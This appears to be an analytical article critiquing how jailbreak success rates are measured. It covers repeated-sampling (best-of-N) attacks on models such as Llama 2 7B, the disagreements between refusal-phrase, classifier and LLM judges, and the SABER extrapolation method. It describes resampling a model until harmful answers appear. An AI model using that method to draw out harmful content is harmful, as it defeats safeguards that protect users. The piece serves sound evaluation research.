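Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three of their judges.

| How success was decided | Requests broken in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 40 of 50 (80%) |
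| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Informal manual review | about 21 of 50 (42%) |

The success rate measured by searching for refusal phrases could have risen from 0% to 100% just because each request was tried 100 times instead of once, with no change in the model's behaviour. Suppose about 4% of responses lack a refusal phrase. With one attempt at each of 50 requests, there is a 12% chance that every response contains a refusal phrase. With 100 attempts at each, there is an even chance that every request gets at least one response without one. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

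In this experiment, the classifier's rate of 80% was nearly twice that of the manual review. Chouldechova and colleagues measured 83% on Llama 2 7B using a classifier released with the same earlier paper, which makes it more plausible that false positives inflated their figure too. The requests and temperatures differed between the two studies, so the ratio may not be the same.

Qwen3-30B came much closer to the manual review, and the two largely agreed on the cases Qwen3-30B had counted as successes. False positives are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 50% success rate it measured, although a false-positive rate of only 0.7% could produce that figure if it judged all 100 responses to each request. The paper doesn't make clear whether it did, or whether a separate scoring model first chose one response for it to judge.

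The manual figure is weak evidence. One researcher judged what counted as a success without written criteria. With 50 requests, the Wilson interval for 42% runs from 29% to 56%, and the manual review's success count differs from Qwen3-30B's by four requests. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, on one small model. Still, a rise from 0% to about 42% is too large to be chance, so repeated requests probably do get harmful answers from this model.

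### Ten successes in a row

An evaluation can require every attempt to succeed, rather than counting a request as broken after one success. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) start from the complaint that published jailbreaks often fail when retried. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges, and counted a jailbreak only if it passed all k evaluations.

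Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, target model and judge. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The fall in the success rate disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes its verdicts repeatable. They conclude that randomness in the judge caused the entire fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the judge's verdicts are inconsistent than that the attacks work inconsistently. If the target model had often complied once and refused the next time, the success rate should have fallen even with a consistent judge.

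Requiring ten positive verdicts removes random false alarms, but it also discards true successes. If a judge misses 10% of true successes at random on each call, only 35% of them (0.90¹⁰) pass all ten calls. A false alarm that the judge repeats every time still passes. So the rate after ten evaluations is not necessarily closer to the truth than the rate after one, and the study doesn't compare either with human labels.

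A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable verdicts from a commercial model either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Five thousand trials or fifty

Monteuuis and colleagues report Wilson intervals based on 5,000 trials, from 1,000 prompts run with five random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in one run of an attack. At a success rate of 80%, the interval is 78.9% to 81.1%.

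The five runs on each prompt form a cluster. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, the design effect would make the 5,000 trials equivalent to about 1,670 independent ones. Even if all five runs on a prompt always gave the same result, there would still be 1,000 independent prompts, and the interval would be little more than twice as wide as with 5,000 independent trials.

A larger problem is that the study may not have used 1,000 prompts. According to the paper, all experiments used a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, and its discussion of the effect of the seed mentions a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". Ten prompts with five seeds would make 50 trials, which would explain why nearly all the rates and differences in the results are multiples of two percentage points.

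| Basis of the interval | 95% interval for a success rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 5,000 independent trials | 78.9% to 81.1% |
| 50 independent trials | 67% to 89% |
| 10 independent prompts | 49% to 94% |

With 50 trials, PAIR's fall from 96% to 80% is a difference of eight runs. A stricter rule can only remove successes, so chance can't explain the direction of the change, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Comparisons between attacks or target models are even less reliable. The researchers could settle the question by publishing the number of distinct requests used to calculate each rate.

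### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Any-of-K rates for large K are expensive to measure. When researchers have already made n attempts at a request and c of them succeeded, they can estimate the chance of success for any smaller K without further attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the standard formula,

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for K = 50 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ gives 39.5%, and the same source shows that this shortcut is biased.

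To estimate success rates beyond n attempts per request, researchers need a model of how the chance of success varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called SABER. It describes this variation with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

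The researchers first make 100 attempts at each request and count the flagged responses. They then find the α and β that make those counts most likely. Finally, they extrapolate from the share of requests that remain unbroken after n attempts:

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^α

If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 0.30 × 0.1^0.5 = 9.5% will be unbroken after 1,000. A small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so additional attempts break them slowly. (One passage in the paper says the reverse, but it contradicts the formula.)

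Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) A simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate was off by 12.04 points. Its error is large because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

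SABER tended to predict too few successes, and its largest error was about six points. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. An earlier method also used a beta distribution but sorted success rates into bins first. Its estimates were consistently too low, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

### What false positives do to the prediction

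The "ground truth" in these tests is the judge's own verdicts on 10,000 responses to each request. The error of 1.66 points therefore measures how well a judge's first 100 verdicts predict its later ones, not whether the verdicts are correct.

The choice of judge made a larger difference than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the any-of-1,000 rate was 97.6% with the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% with GPT-4.1-mini. Across the six pairings of attack and target model, the rate was always higher with the HarmBench classifier, by 4.1 percentage points on average. The rates from both judges could also be too high, because each of the 1,000 attempts is another chance for a false positive.

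False positives do the most damage on requests with almost no chance of success, because the long-run forecast is most sensitive to them. If the false positive rate F is 1% on every request, each attempt has at least a 1% chance of producing a flagged response, so no request appears almost unbreakable in the data.

The error can go undetected even when F varies. Suppose a target model never produces a true success, and the judge's false-positive rate follows a beta distribution across requests with a mean of 1% and α = 0.5. The judge would report 43% of requests as broken after 100 attempts and 78% after 1,000. SABER would predict the 78% figure quite well from the first 100 attempts, so its measured error would be small even though the true success rate is zero.

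Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which some requests are unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%. This extension would not solve the problem, because after enough attempts, false positives would make the unbreakable requests look broken too.

The study collected about 19 million judge verdicts, but checking the selected responses would take far fewer human labels. With 159 requests in each of the 12 combinations, labeling the first flagged response to every request would take at most 1,908 labels.
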